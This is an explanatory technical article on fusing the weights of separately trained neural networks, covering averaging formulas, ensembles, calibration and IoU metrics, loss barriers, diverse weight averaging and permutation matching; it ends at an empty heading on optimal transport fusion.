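# Fusing the weights of separately trained neural networks for safety-relevant predictions

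## What weight fusion is and why it is proposed for safety

Weight fusion, also called weight averaging or model merging, combines two or more trained neural networks into one by averaging their weights, the numbers learned during training. The networks must share an architecture, meaning the same layers of the same sizes, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. The fused network is the same size as each original. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the technique to work from 2018, including a method that averages snapshots from a single training run. By 2022, according to *BUMP* (2026), researchers were also averaging several networks that had started from the same weights and trained further with different settings.

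Weight fusion is proposed for safety mostly because it reduces the computing needed for each prediction. A car has to recognise pedestrians many times a second using a computer of limited power. Running several networks and combining their predictions usually reduces errors, but it multiplies the computing. In *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation*, Sämann, Hammam and colleagues (2022) propose fusion for driving to get much of that benefit while running only one network.

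### Weights, training runs and checkpoints

A neural network computes its output by repeatedly multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results, with simple nonlinear steps in between. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates the basic operation with a model that has two inputs, 6 and 10. If the weights are 1.5 and 0.4 and the constant term is 2.2, the output is 2.2 + (1.5 × 6) + (0.4 × 10) = 15.2. Large networks do the same thing with millions or billions of weights.

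Training searches for weights that give a low loss, which is a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. The network processes a batch of examples whose correct answers are known. The training algorithm then calculates how each weight affects the loss, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. A training run is one execution of this whole procedure, from starting weights to final weights.

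Parts of a training run are random, typically the starting weights and the order of the examples. A random seed is the number that fixes these choices, so two runs with different seeds end with different weights even if everything else is the same. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in a run. Fine-tuning is further training from an existing checkpoint, often on narrower data. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, counts pretrained weights, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned weights all as model weights, and any of them can be averaged.

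Separately trained networks can have a shared start, where training begins from the same weights, usually those of a pretrained network, or an independent start, where each network begins from different random weights in every layer. Song and Zheng regard a shared pretrained start as the most important condition for merging language models. Results from one kind of start do not necessarily carry over to the other.

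### The fusion formula

The networks that go into the average are the parent networks, and the network that comes out is the fused network. For two parents A and B the formula is

fused = alpha × A + (1 − alpha) × B

where alpha, the fusion coefficient, lies between 0 and 1. The calculation runs weight by weight. If a particular weight is 1.5 in A and 1.1 in B, an alpha of 0.5 gives 1.3 and an alpha of 0.25 gives 1.2. At alpha = 1 the formula returns A, and at alpha = 0 it returns B. A developer can simply take 0.5, or try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes the unequal version as potentially the stronger of the two, provided that the coefficients are well chosen.

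With several parents, each gets its own coefficient and the coefficients sum to one:

fused = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + … + λₙWₙ

Importance scores of 2, 1 and 1, for example, become coefficients of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on language models for finance and Thai, rewrites the same sum for parents with a common starting network:

fused = W_base + λ₁(W₁ − W_base) + … + λₙ(Wₙ − W_base)

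Each difference in brackets is a task vector, the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. In this form, fusion keeps the common starting network and averages only the changes each run made to it. This does not apply to parents with independent starts, which have no common starting network.

### Ensembles, distillation and sensor fusion

A prediction ensemble is the method most similar to weight fusion. It keeps all the networks, runs each on the input, and averages their outputs or takes a vote. The outputs may be probabilities or logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. The 2016 paper *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* tested whether ensembles could estimate uncertainty as well as improve predictions. However, k networks take roughly k times as much computation as one. Sämann and colleagues give the running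 time of their four-member ensemble as four times that of the fused network. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Model Fusion*, add that all the members must also be stored.

Distillation also produces a single network, by training a new and usually smaller one, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more teachers. Only the student has to be run afterwards, and it may need less compute than a parent. Distillation requires another training run and the data for it, whereas fusion requires no training beyond that of the parents, only some test runs if the developer wants to tune alpha.

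*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, uses "sensor fusion" to mean combining several sensors that observe the same scene, such as stereo cameras or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Unlike weight fusion, sensor fusion adds information at the input, and it requires extra sensors and more data processing. A car could use both methods by running a weight-fused network on the combined sensor data.

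### What counts as a reliable prediction

The reliability of a safety-relevant prediction has at least four parts: accuracy, recall on the critical classes, calibration, and behaviour under distribution shift. A network can improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is misleading when the important class is rare. Google gives the example of a city with 25 days of snow in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate but misses every snowy day.

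Precision and recall deal with one class at a time. Recall is the share of real cases that the network finds, and precision is the share of its reported cases that are real. In street-scene recognition the usual task is semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Suppose that a network finds 80 pedestrian pixels, misses 20, and labels 20 pixels of pavement as pedestrian:

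- precision = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80
- recall = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80
- intersection over union (IoU) = 80 / (80 + 20 + 20) = 0.67

IoU divides the number of correctly found pedestrian pixels by the number of pixels that are pedestrian in reality, in the prediction, or in both. Segmentation results are usually summarized by mean IoU, the average over the classes. IoU counts a missed pixel and a false one equally, although a missed pedestrian may lead to a collision and a false one may lead to unnecessary braking. If a second network finds only 75 of the 100 pedestrian pixels but predicts no false ones, its IoU is 0.75, clearly better than the first network's 0.67, even though its recall is lower (0.75 instead of 0.80).

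IoU also depends on object size. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), which introduced a widely used set of street images, notes that ordinary IoU favours objects that cover a large area. If a network finds every pixel of a nearby pedestrian covering 9,900 pixels, misses a distant one covering 100, and marks no false pixels, its IoU is 0.99. The Cityscapes paper adds an instance-level IoU, which weights each pixel by the average object size in the class divided by the size of the object the pixel belongs to. If these two people were the only pedestrians in the data, that score would be 0.50. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) goes further by computing IoU per image and, where the labels permit, per object.

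Calibration is the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. It matters to any system that acts on confidence, for instance by slowing the car when recognition is unsure. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n predictions by confidence into bins of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the share of predictions in that bin. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula, here in slightly different notation:

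ECE = Σ (number of predictions in bin / n) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Suppose 800 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and another 200 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.45. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap by its share of the predictions, which gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. An unweighted average of the two gaps would give 0.125, so ECE values are comparable only between studies that use the same formula. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and equals 0.20 here.

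Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. A network trained on images of dry streets in daylight will at some point be used in fog, snow and darkness. It can score well on any of the measures above when tested on images from the familiar conditions, yet score badly on images from the others.

### The case for fusion in four premises

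The argument that fusion makes safety-relevant predictions more reliable needs all of the following:

1. Separately trained networks have different weak spots.
2. Averaging their predictions cancels part of their errors.
3. Averaging their weights approximates averaging their predictions.
4. The gain reaches the cases that matter for safety.

There is good evidence that separately trained networks have different weak spots, at least when they start from independent random weights. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images.

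Averaging predictions can exploit such differences. If one network gives a pedestrian pixel a probability of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and the other gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the error disappears. If the first network had given only 0.6, the average would be 0.45 and the error would remain. In practice, averaging tends to reduce the overall error rate. In a second ImageNet experiment, Yan and colleagues measured error rates of about 30.3% for single networks and about 26% for ensembles. The ensembles had 187 million parameters in total, compared with 12 million for one network, and fusion is meant to avoid this increase in size.

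Premise 3 is where fusion differs from ensembles. *TPMM-DPO* calls merging "parameter-space ensembling", which is exact for a purely linear model like the two-input example above, because averaging the weights also averages the outputs. The nonlinear steps in a real network break this equality. For example, suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight and outputs zero whenever the product is negative, and the weight is 1 in network A and −1 in network B. For an input of 2, the outputs are 2 and 0, which average 1, but the fused weight is 0, so the fused output is 0. Song and Zheng attribute the success of fusion after a shared start to fine-tuned networks tending to stay close together in a region of low loss, with no loss barrier (a rise in loss on the straight line between their weights).

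This is in tension with premise 1, because parents with similar weights also tend to make similar errors. Sämann and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned a street-scene network at different learning rates. The developer wants parents whose weights are close enough to average but whose errors differ enough to offset one another.

### New errors

Suppose the average works well. Two parents and their fused network each classify the same 1,000 images. Each parent gets 50 wrong and the fused network gets 40 wrong, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. However, 15 of those 40 errors are new errors, meaning inputs that every parent classifies correctly and the fused network gets wrong. The other 25 are on images that at least one parent also got wrong.

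The accuracy of 96% would be the same with no new errors at all, or with 40 of them. It cannot settle premise 4.

An ensemble that averages the parents' probabilities could not have made these 15 errors. If both parents rank the correct class first, it also ranks first in the average, whatever the value of alpha. So on each of the 15 images, the fused network must have predicted a different class from the ensemble it is supposed to approximate. Premise 3 can hold on average and still fail on particular inputs, and those inputs may be important.

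Research on software updates has a closely related concept called the negative flip, which is an input that an old model classified correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Yan and colleagues found that replacing AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on 3% of images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases negative flips include inputs classified with high confidence. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) observes that a new model can have a lower error rate than the old one and still fail on different samples.

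A new error is a stricter notion than a negative flip, because every parent must have been right, not just one earlier model. In the example, replacing either parent with the fused network would cause at least 15 negative flips, and possibly more, since images that only the other parent got wrong can also count. The update studies compare separate networks, so their rates don't estimate how often fusion causes new errors. They do show that an updated network can have a lower error rate than the earlier one and still get some inputs wrong that the earlier one got right.

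The number of errors alone does not show whether the fused network is safer. The 15 new errors might be confusions between two kinds of vegetation, while the corrected images include pedestrians whom one parent had missed. The reverse is equally possible. To find out, a developer has to run every parent and the fused network on the same inputs and compare the results case by case for each critical class and driving condition.

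## When averaging weights acts like averaging predictions

Fusion is most likely to work when the parents' weights are close together, as they usually are when the parents start training from the same weights. For such parents, the first three premises have reasonable support: separately trained networks make different errors, averaging their predictions cancels part of the error, and averaging their weights gives nearly the same output as averaging their predictions.

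### How differently separate runs err

In the best-known measurements of networks trained from independent starts, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019, *Deep Ensembles*) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and counted how often two networks predicted different classes for the same image. Two networks that disagree can't both be right, so this count is a fair guide to how much their errors differ. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed. Networks from different random seeds were about equally accurate but disagreed much more, and their weights pointed in essentially unrelated directions.

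Fort and colleagues tested whether altering a finished network could produce the same variety with less computation. They moved its weights in random directions, switched off random units, and drew new weights from a distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. The altered networks still made predictions much like the original's, in some cases even after the weights had moved a long way.

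The difference persists on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and measured how far the networks' probabilities were from their average. The result was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for snapshots of one run, where zero means identical predictions. Averaging snapshots would therefore reduce misplaced confidence on such images less than averaging independent runs.

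Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Both produced some disagreement, but varying the starting weights produced more. Parents with a shared start lack this larger source of variety and can differ only through factors such as the order of examples, the training settings and the data.

Even independently trained networks share many errors. If two ten-class networks were each 90% accurate and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues calculated this kind of upper limit for their own networks and found that the networks disagreed less often than that.

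*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) provides the evidence for shared starts. The experiments used OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Networks were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, "Art". For each pair of networks, the researchers measured the ratio of errors made by only one network to errors made by both. This ratio was higher for two runs from the same starting weights than for two snapshots of one run. It rose further when the runs' settings differed more or when they used different training data. Premise 1 therefore also holds for shared starts, in a weaker form, and a developer has some control over how strongly it holds.

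### What averaging predictions gains

Suppose that M networks each predict a number, that each prediction has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. The variance of the average adds up M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, and divides the total by M²:

variance of the average = (Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²) / M² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With four networks, the variance is 0.85σ² at ρ = 0.8 and 0.40σ² at ρ = 0.2. Twenty networks at ρ = 0.8 still have a variance of 0.81σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.80σ² unless the correlation is also lowered. This fits the remark in the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) that ensembles commonly have five members and gain little from more.

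The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from run to run. If every network mistakes a person on a poster for a real pedestrian, their average makes the same mistake. Reducing variance also doesn't guarantee a matching gain in classification accuracy, because a predicted class changes only when averaging moves a different class into first place. The number of images corrected therefore depends on how many are borderline as well as on how much the variance falls.

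### From averaged predictions to averaged weights

Premise 3 requires the fused network's output to be close to the average of the parents' outputs. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its slope and curvature there, shows when to expect this.

Let f be one output of the network for a fixed input, for instance the raw score for "pedestrian", regarded as a function of the weights. Let A and B be the parents' weights, F = alpha × A + (1 − alpha) × B the fused weights, and d = A − B the difference between the parents. Then A = F + (1 − alpha)d and B = F − alpha × d. With g for the slope of f at F (the vector of first derivatives) and H for its curvature there (the matrix of second derivatives), the parents' outputs are approximately

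f(A) ≈ f(F) + (1 − alpha) gᵀd + ½(1 − alpha)² dᵀHd

f(B) ≈ f(F) − alpha gᵀd + ½ alpha² dᵀHd

Now average the two lines, with weight alpha on the first and 1 − alpha on the second. The slope terms cancel exactly, because one parent lies on each side of F at distances that balance. Only the curvature terms remain:

averaged prediction − fused prediction ≈ ½ alpha(1 − alpha) dᵀHd

The gap grows with the square of the distance between the parents. It is largest at alpha = 0.5 and about a third as large at alpha = 0.1, but at 0.1 the average is almost entirely one parent, so averaging brings little benefit. Ramé and colleagues prove that, for any number of parents, the gap is of the order of the squared distance from the fused weights to the farthest parent.

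Suppose each network has a single weight w and outputs f(w) = w². If the parents have weights 1 + δ and 1 − δ, and alpha = 0.5, the fused weight is 1 and so is the fused output. The average of the parents' outputs is ((1 + δ)² + (1 − δ)²)/2 = 1 + δ², which differs from the fused output by exactly δ².

| δ | Parents' outputs | Averaged prediction | Fused prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 and 0.81 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
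| 1 | 4 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.1 the parents' outputs differ by 0.40, forty times the gap. At δ = 1 they differ by 4, only four times the gap. For small distances, the disagreement between the parents grows in proportion to the distance, while the gap grows with the square of the distance. Premises 1 and 3 can therefore both hold despite the tension between them, because there is a range of distances in which the parents differ enough to make different errors but are close enough for averaging their weights to work.

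The width of this range for a real network has to be measured. H has one row and one column for every weight, and it differs from input to input, so the gap can be negligible on most images and large on a few. The expansion also assumes a smooth function. In the earlier example of a unit that outputs zero for negative products, the parents' weights were 1 and −1, so the fused weight was 0, which is at the kink, where the second derivative doesn't exist. Networks contain many such kinks, and there are more of them between parents that are further apart.

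H can make the difference positive or negative, so the fused prediction can be the better of the two. In OfficeHome experiments with two to nine parents, Ramé and colleagues found that fused networks were slightly but consistently more accurate than ensembles of the same parents, though they don't fully explain why. Because they compared accuracies, the result supports premise 3 on average but doesn't rule out new errors.

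### Stochastic weight averaging

The closest parents of all are snapshots of a single run. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which works as follows:

1. Train a network in the usual way, for the full planned time or, say, three quarters of it.
2. Continue with a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) that stays high, or that repeatedly falls and jumps back up. The weights then keep moving instead of settling.
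3. Save the weights after each pass through the data, or whenever the learning rate reaches its lowest value.
4. Average all the saved weights. A running average is enough: with n snapshots already in it, the new average is (n × old average + new weights)/(n + 1).
5. If the network uses batch normalization, run the training data through the averaged network once.

Step 5 is easy to overlook. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using means and standard deviations collected during training. Training never used the averaged weights, so the stored statistics don't fit them.

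Izmailov and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, and more than 0.4 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ten additional passes through the data improved accuracy by 0.8 points for two common architectures. The method added almost no computation to training. They present it as an approximation to an ensemble of the snapshots.

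SWA averages snapshots of one training run, which differ less from each other than separately trained networks do. It matters here because it started a debate about why weight averaging helps.

### The flat-minimum explanation and its problems

Izmailov and colleagues explain the gains by the shape of the loss. Training at a high learning rate keeps the weights moving around the edge of a region of good solutions, and the average of several points on the edge lies closer to the middle. This average is often slightly worse on the training data. However, the loss on new data has a similar shape shifted a little to one side, and the shift can put a point at the edge outside the good region while a point in the middle stays within it. On this view, a solution in a wide, flat region of low loss is better because it tolerates the shift.

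The averaged network does lie in a flatter place. When the weights were moved in ten random directions, it took a much larger move from the SWA weights than from ordinary weights to raise the error by a given amount.

This shows that averaging and flatness occur together, but not that flatness causes the improvement. Izmailov and colleagues themselves mention two reasons for doubt. Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 that all known definitions of sharpness are unsatisfactory and can't by themselves explain why networks do well on new data. Also in 2017, Chaudhari and colleagues designed a training method that explicitly looks for wide regions. It found them, but the resulting networks did only about as well on new data as those trained the ordinary way.

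Ramé and colleagues add an objection about distribution shift. Their best evidence comes from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to find flat regions by lowering the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. If averaging helped because of flatness, SAM should help about as much, and combining the two should help more. The table gives average accuracy in percent on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections in which the test images come from a style or place absent from training. Ramé and colleagues took the figures from earlier work by Cha and colleagues, whose method SWAD averages weights along one run.

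| Training method | Without averaging | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3 | 66.9 |
| SAM | 64.5 | 65.5 |

SAM alone gained 1.2 points and averaging alone gained 3.6. Combining them did worse than averaging alone, although Ramé and colleagues found in a similar experiment of their own that the combination gave the flattest solution. They also found that snapshots from a SAM run make more similar errors than snapshots from an ordinary run. This fits the view that averaging, like an ensemble, works mainly by cancelling differences between the parents.

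Earlier work cited by Ramé and colleagues found that SAM and averaging do combine well on data like the training data, so flatness may still account for part of the gain there. In *On Defining Neural Averaging*, Lee and Ngo wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear why a plain average of weights works so well.

### When two runs stay connected

Separate runs can drift apart until their average no longer works. The usual test is the loss barrier, for which Li and colleagues give a formula. With L for the loss, and in the notation used above:

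barrier = largest value over alpha of { L(alpha × A + (1 − alpha) × B) − [alpha × L(A) + (1 − alpha) × L(B)] }

Suppose the parents have losses of 0.2 and 0.4, so the straight-line value halfway between them is 0.3. If the fused network at that midpoint has a loss of 1.5, and the excess over the straight line is nowhere larger, the barrier is 1.2. Linear mode connectivity means that the barrier is close to zero. Independent runs typically have a large barrier between them. Li and colleagues cite a case where the error at the midpoint was close to 90% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

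Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) investigated how much of their training two runs must share for the loss barrier between them to disappear. They trained one network up to a chosen point, copied it, and finished training the copies with different random noise, such as a different order of examples. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two results, and repeated the experiment with different branching points. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) summarize the finding by saying that networks that share the first part of their training path can end up linearly connected.

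Zhang and colleagues also ran a branching experiment, with a fixed total training time. When the runs separated early, the loss was high along the line between their weights. When they separated later, the loss dipped along that line, and the fused network had a lower loss than its parents. A barrier of zero means only that the fused network is about as good as its parents, so fusion needs this dip to improve on them.

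Starting from the same pretrained network usually provides the connection. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from a shared pretrained network can be joined by a straight line along which the error stays low. Ramé and colleagues build their method on this result. One can think of pretraining as a long period of shared training before the runs separate. By then, most of what the networks need is already in the weights, and fine-tuning changes them comparatively little.

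"Usually" is the right word, since fine-tuning can still move the weights too far.

### Diverse weight averaging

Ramé and colleagues set out to get as much variety as possible from parents that can still be averaged. Their method, diverse weight averaging (DiWA), fine-tunes one pretrained network many times with moderately different settings and averages the results. It rests on a formula for the expected squared error of a fused network with M parents:

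expected error = bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + locality term

- Bias is the error that remains in the average over all possible runs. Fusion doesn't reduce it.
- Variance is the amount by which the prediction of one run differs from that average. Fusion divides it by M.
- Covariance is the extent to which two runs deviate in the same direction. It is low when the parents err differently.
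- The locality term is the price of averaging weights instead of predictions. It grows with the squared distance between the parents and their average.

Without the locality term, this is the error of an ensemble, and writing the covariance as ρσ² gives the variance formula above. The trade-off is that more varied training lowers the covariance but raises the locality term.

The formula also indicates which changes in conditions fusion can help with. If the test images only look different from the training images, separate runs tend to give more scattered answers, and averaging reduces the scatter. Ramé and colleagues derive this for very wide networks under simplifying assumptions. If the relation between image and answer has changed, all the runs have learned the same outdated rule, and the error is mostly bias, which averaging does not reduce. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this limitation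 on coloured digits whose colour indicated the right answer in training and the wrong one in the test.

To find out where the locality term starts to dominate, researchers fused 20 networks at a time and compared each fused network with an ensemble of the same 20. All the networks started from the same pretrained image encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent on OfficeHome's "Art" pictures.

| Start of the final layer | Training settings | Fused network | Ensemble |
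|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild range | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different | Mild range | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared | Extreme range | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Giving each network its own random final layer made the networks more varied. The ensemble gained 1.4 points from this, but the fused network lost 2.3, even though all the other layers started from the same weights. Extreme settings, including learning rates several times higher, made the individual networks worse. This hurt the ensemble too, but the fused network lost more than ten points. A developer who checks only that all the networks came from the same pretrained network could miss either problem.

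On DomainBed, a fusion of 60 networks reached an average accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 66.9% for SWAD, the previous best, and 65.6% for single networks trained from the same start. Part of the advantage comes from fusing more networks, as accuracy was 67.1% with five and 67.6% with 20. The 60 runs also used three different splits of the data.

Fusion performs about as well as an ensemble. With 20 members each, fusion scored 67.6% and the ensemble 67.2% when the final layer had received some training before the runs separated. When the runs shared an untrained final layer, the ensemble scored 67.1% and fusion 66.8%. Matching an ensemble is a good result for fusion, which runs one network instead of 20 to make a prediction. However, fusion doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, and the main DomainBed comparison took 2,640 training runs.

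Poor parent networks can also lower the fused network's accuracy. On one of the five collections, with the untrained final layer, averaging the weights of all 20 networks scored 48.9%, compared with 51.0% for the ensemble. Ramé and colleagues attribute the gap to a few bad runs. They raised the score to 50.5% by ranking the parents on validation data and adding each one only if it didn't lower the fused network's accuracy. Model soups, a related method, select networks in a similar way.

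### How training noise affects fusion

The settings that DiWA varies also determine how noisy each run is. A training step estimates the best direction from one batch of examples, and the estimate differs at random from what the full data would give. Zhang and colleagues studied how this noise affects the success of fusion. They summarize it in one number, the effective noise scale, which for a given dataset and augmentation is proportional to

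learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum))

The noise in training scales with learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum)), where momentum is the share of earlier steps that carries over into the next one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, this expression equals 0.0078 for batches of 128 images and 0.0625 for batches of 16, so the smaller batches make training eight times as noisy.

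Their basic experiment used ResNet-18, a mid-sized image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100. They trained one network at a constant learning rate and saved it every 20 passes through the data. From each saved checkpoint they trained two branches with a falling learning rate, averaged their weights equally (alpha = 0.5), and compared the fused network's accuracy with a single branch's.

The settings were hard to interpret one at a time, because raising the learning rate made fusion less useful with batches of 16 but more useful with batches of 128 or 256. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the gain from fusion against the noise scale, the curves lined up. The gain was small at low noise, peaked at a moderately high level, and then fell.

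Up to the peak, more noise can considerably increase the gain from fusion. Parents trained at a learning rate of 0.2 gained a median of 1.2 percentage points, and parents trained at 0.01 gained 0.2, although single networks of both kinds reached about 75%. Smaller batches and higher momentum had similar effects. So did stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, but only in networks with normalization layers.

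The results at low noise are probably weak because the two branches end up too similar. Zhang and colleagues compared the signals in the networks' second-to-last layers and found that they matched closely after low-noise training and less closely after noisier training, where fusion gave larger gains. Too much noise makes training unstable or the fusion unsuccessful. This is the same trade-off as before, but here ordinary training settings control it.

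The study also complicates the flat-minimum explanation. In networks trained from scratch, the higher learning rates that made fusion more useful led to sharper minima. In networks fine-tuned from a pretrained start, performance was less sensitive to the averaging coefficients after training at higher learning rates, which suggests a flatter surface. Flatness around the parent networks is therefore not a reliable sign that they will fuse well.

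Zhang and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee and did not test very large networks. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained image encoder on satellite pictures at several learning rates, with three seeds for each, and fused the networks in pairs. The gain from fusion rose almost in proportion to the learning rate, and was four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. Yet the best fused networks came from a moderate rate, because the networks trained at the highest rate performed worst before fusion. For example, if fusion lifts one pair from 70% to 74% and another from 73% to 75%, the second pair gives the better network despite its smaller gain. A developer should therefore choose the training settings by the performance of the fused network.

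## Fusing networks trained from different random starts

When two networks start from different random weights in every layer, plain averaging of their weights usually produces a network that performs very poorly. The main reason is that the units in a layer have no fixed order, so two networks can learn similar features but store them in different places, and averaging then mixes unrelated weights. Most remedies reorder the units of one network before averaging. On small images, this can bring the fused network's performance close to that of the original two, especially if the networks are wide, but a large gap remains on ImageNet.

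None of this applies directly to the street-scene networks of Sämann and colleagues, whose backbones were pretrained.

### A two-unit example

The smallest useful case has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight and adds the two products.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
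|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | x |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

For x = 3, A's units give 3 and 0, so the output is 1 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 3. For x = −3, they give 0 and 3, so the output is −3. B produces the same outputs with its units in the opposite order.

At alpha = 0.5 every fused weight is zero. Other coefficients also fail, since the fused output is (2 × alpha − 1)²x. At alpha = 0.75, this is a quarter of the correct value. An ensemble of A and B would output x at any alpha. Both A and B are correct on every input, so the failure comes entirely from averaging their weights.

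Swapping B's two units solves the problem, as long as each unit keeps its own input and output weights. B still computes x, but its weights now match A's, so averaging the two networks gives those same weights.

### Permutation symmetry and the one-basin conjecture

Reordering the units of a hidden layer does not change what a network computes, as long as each unit keeps its own connections. Let W be the weights into the layer, b its constant terms and V the weights out of it. Let P be a permutation matrix, a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders a list. Replacing W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ leaves what the network computes unchanged, because Pᵀ undoes P.

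*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent orderings at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. The random seed determines which ordering a training run reaches, so two independent runs will almost certainly reach different ones.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that differences in the order of units account for the loss barrier between independent runs. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) state the conjecture formally in *REPAIR*. Roughly, if a network is wide enough, the barrier between almost any two solutions found by ordinary training is close to zero once the units of one are put in the right order. Independent solutions would then share a single basin, a connected region of low loss, up to permutation.

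The conjecture covers only solutions that ordinary training finds. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed other low-loss weights that no reordering can connect, so the shared basin, if it exists, depends on the training method as well as the architecture. They also point out that the conjecture is nearly impossible to disprove for realistic networks, because a good ordering may exist among the 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possibilities even if a search fails to find it.

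### Matching units by their activations

One way to find the ordering is to compare how the units respond to data:

1. Run the same batch of inputs through both networks and record the output of every hidden unit.
2. For one layer, calculate the correlation between each unit in A and each unit in B.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the correlations of the pairs add up to as much as possible.
4. Reorder B's units to match, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, and repeat for the other layers.
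5. Average the weights.

Step 3 is a linear assignment problem. Choosing the most correlated pair first can lower the total correlation. Suppose unit A1 has a correlation of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.7 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.5. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the pairing with the highest total without trying every one.

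Each layer's pairing is independent of the others, and recording the activations takes at most one pass through the training data. But some networks have residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. In these networks, all layers that feed into the same shortcut must use the same reordering, or the network's function changes.

### Matching units by their weights

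Git Re-Basin is best known for a method that uses no data. It looks for the reordering of B that brings its weights as close as possible to A's. This is a sensible goal because fusion approximates an ensemble best when the parents are close together.

For a unit in A and a unit in B, the matching score is

score = (incoming weights in A · incoming weights in B) + (outgoing weights in A · outgoing weights in B)

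where the dot means multiplying corresponding weights and adding the results. In the two-unit example, A's first unit and B's first unit score (1 × −1) + (1 × −1) = −2, while A's first unit and B's second score (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2. Keeping B's order gives a total of −4 and swapping gives 4. The swap also reduces the squared distance between the networks from 16 to 0.

With several hidden layers the problem becomes circular. A unit's incoming weights come from the units of the layer before and its outgoing weights lead to the units of the layer after, so its score depends on how those layers are ordered. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best ordering for all layers at once is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known. They settle for a good solution instead:

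1. Start with B in its original order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each layer, hold the neighbouring layers fixed, calculate the scores, solve the linear assignment problem and reorder the units.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

This takes seconds to a few minutes. In their experiments it performed about as well as activation matching, although it doesn't use the data. A third method trains the ordering directly for low loss at the midpoint. It gave slightly better results but took far more computation.

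### Optimal transport fusion

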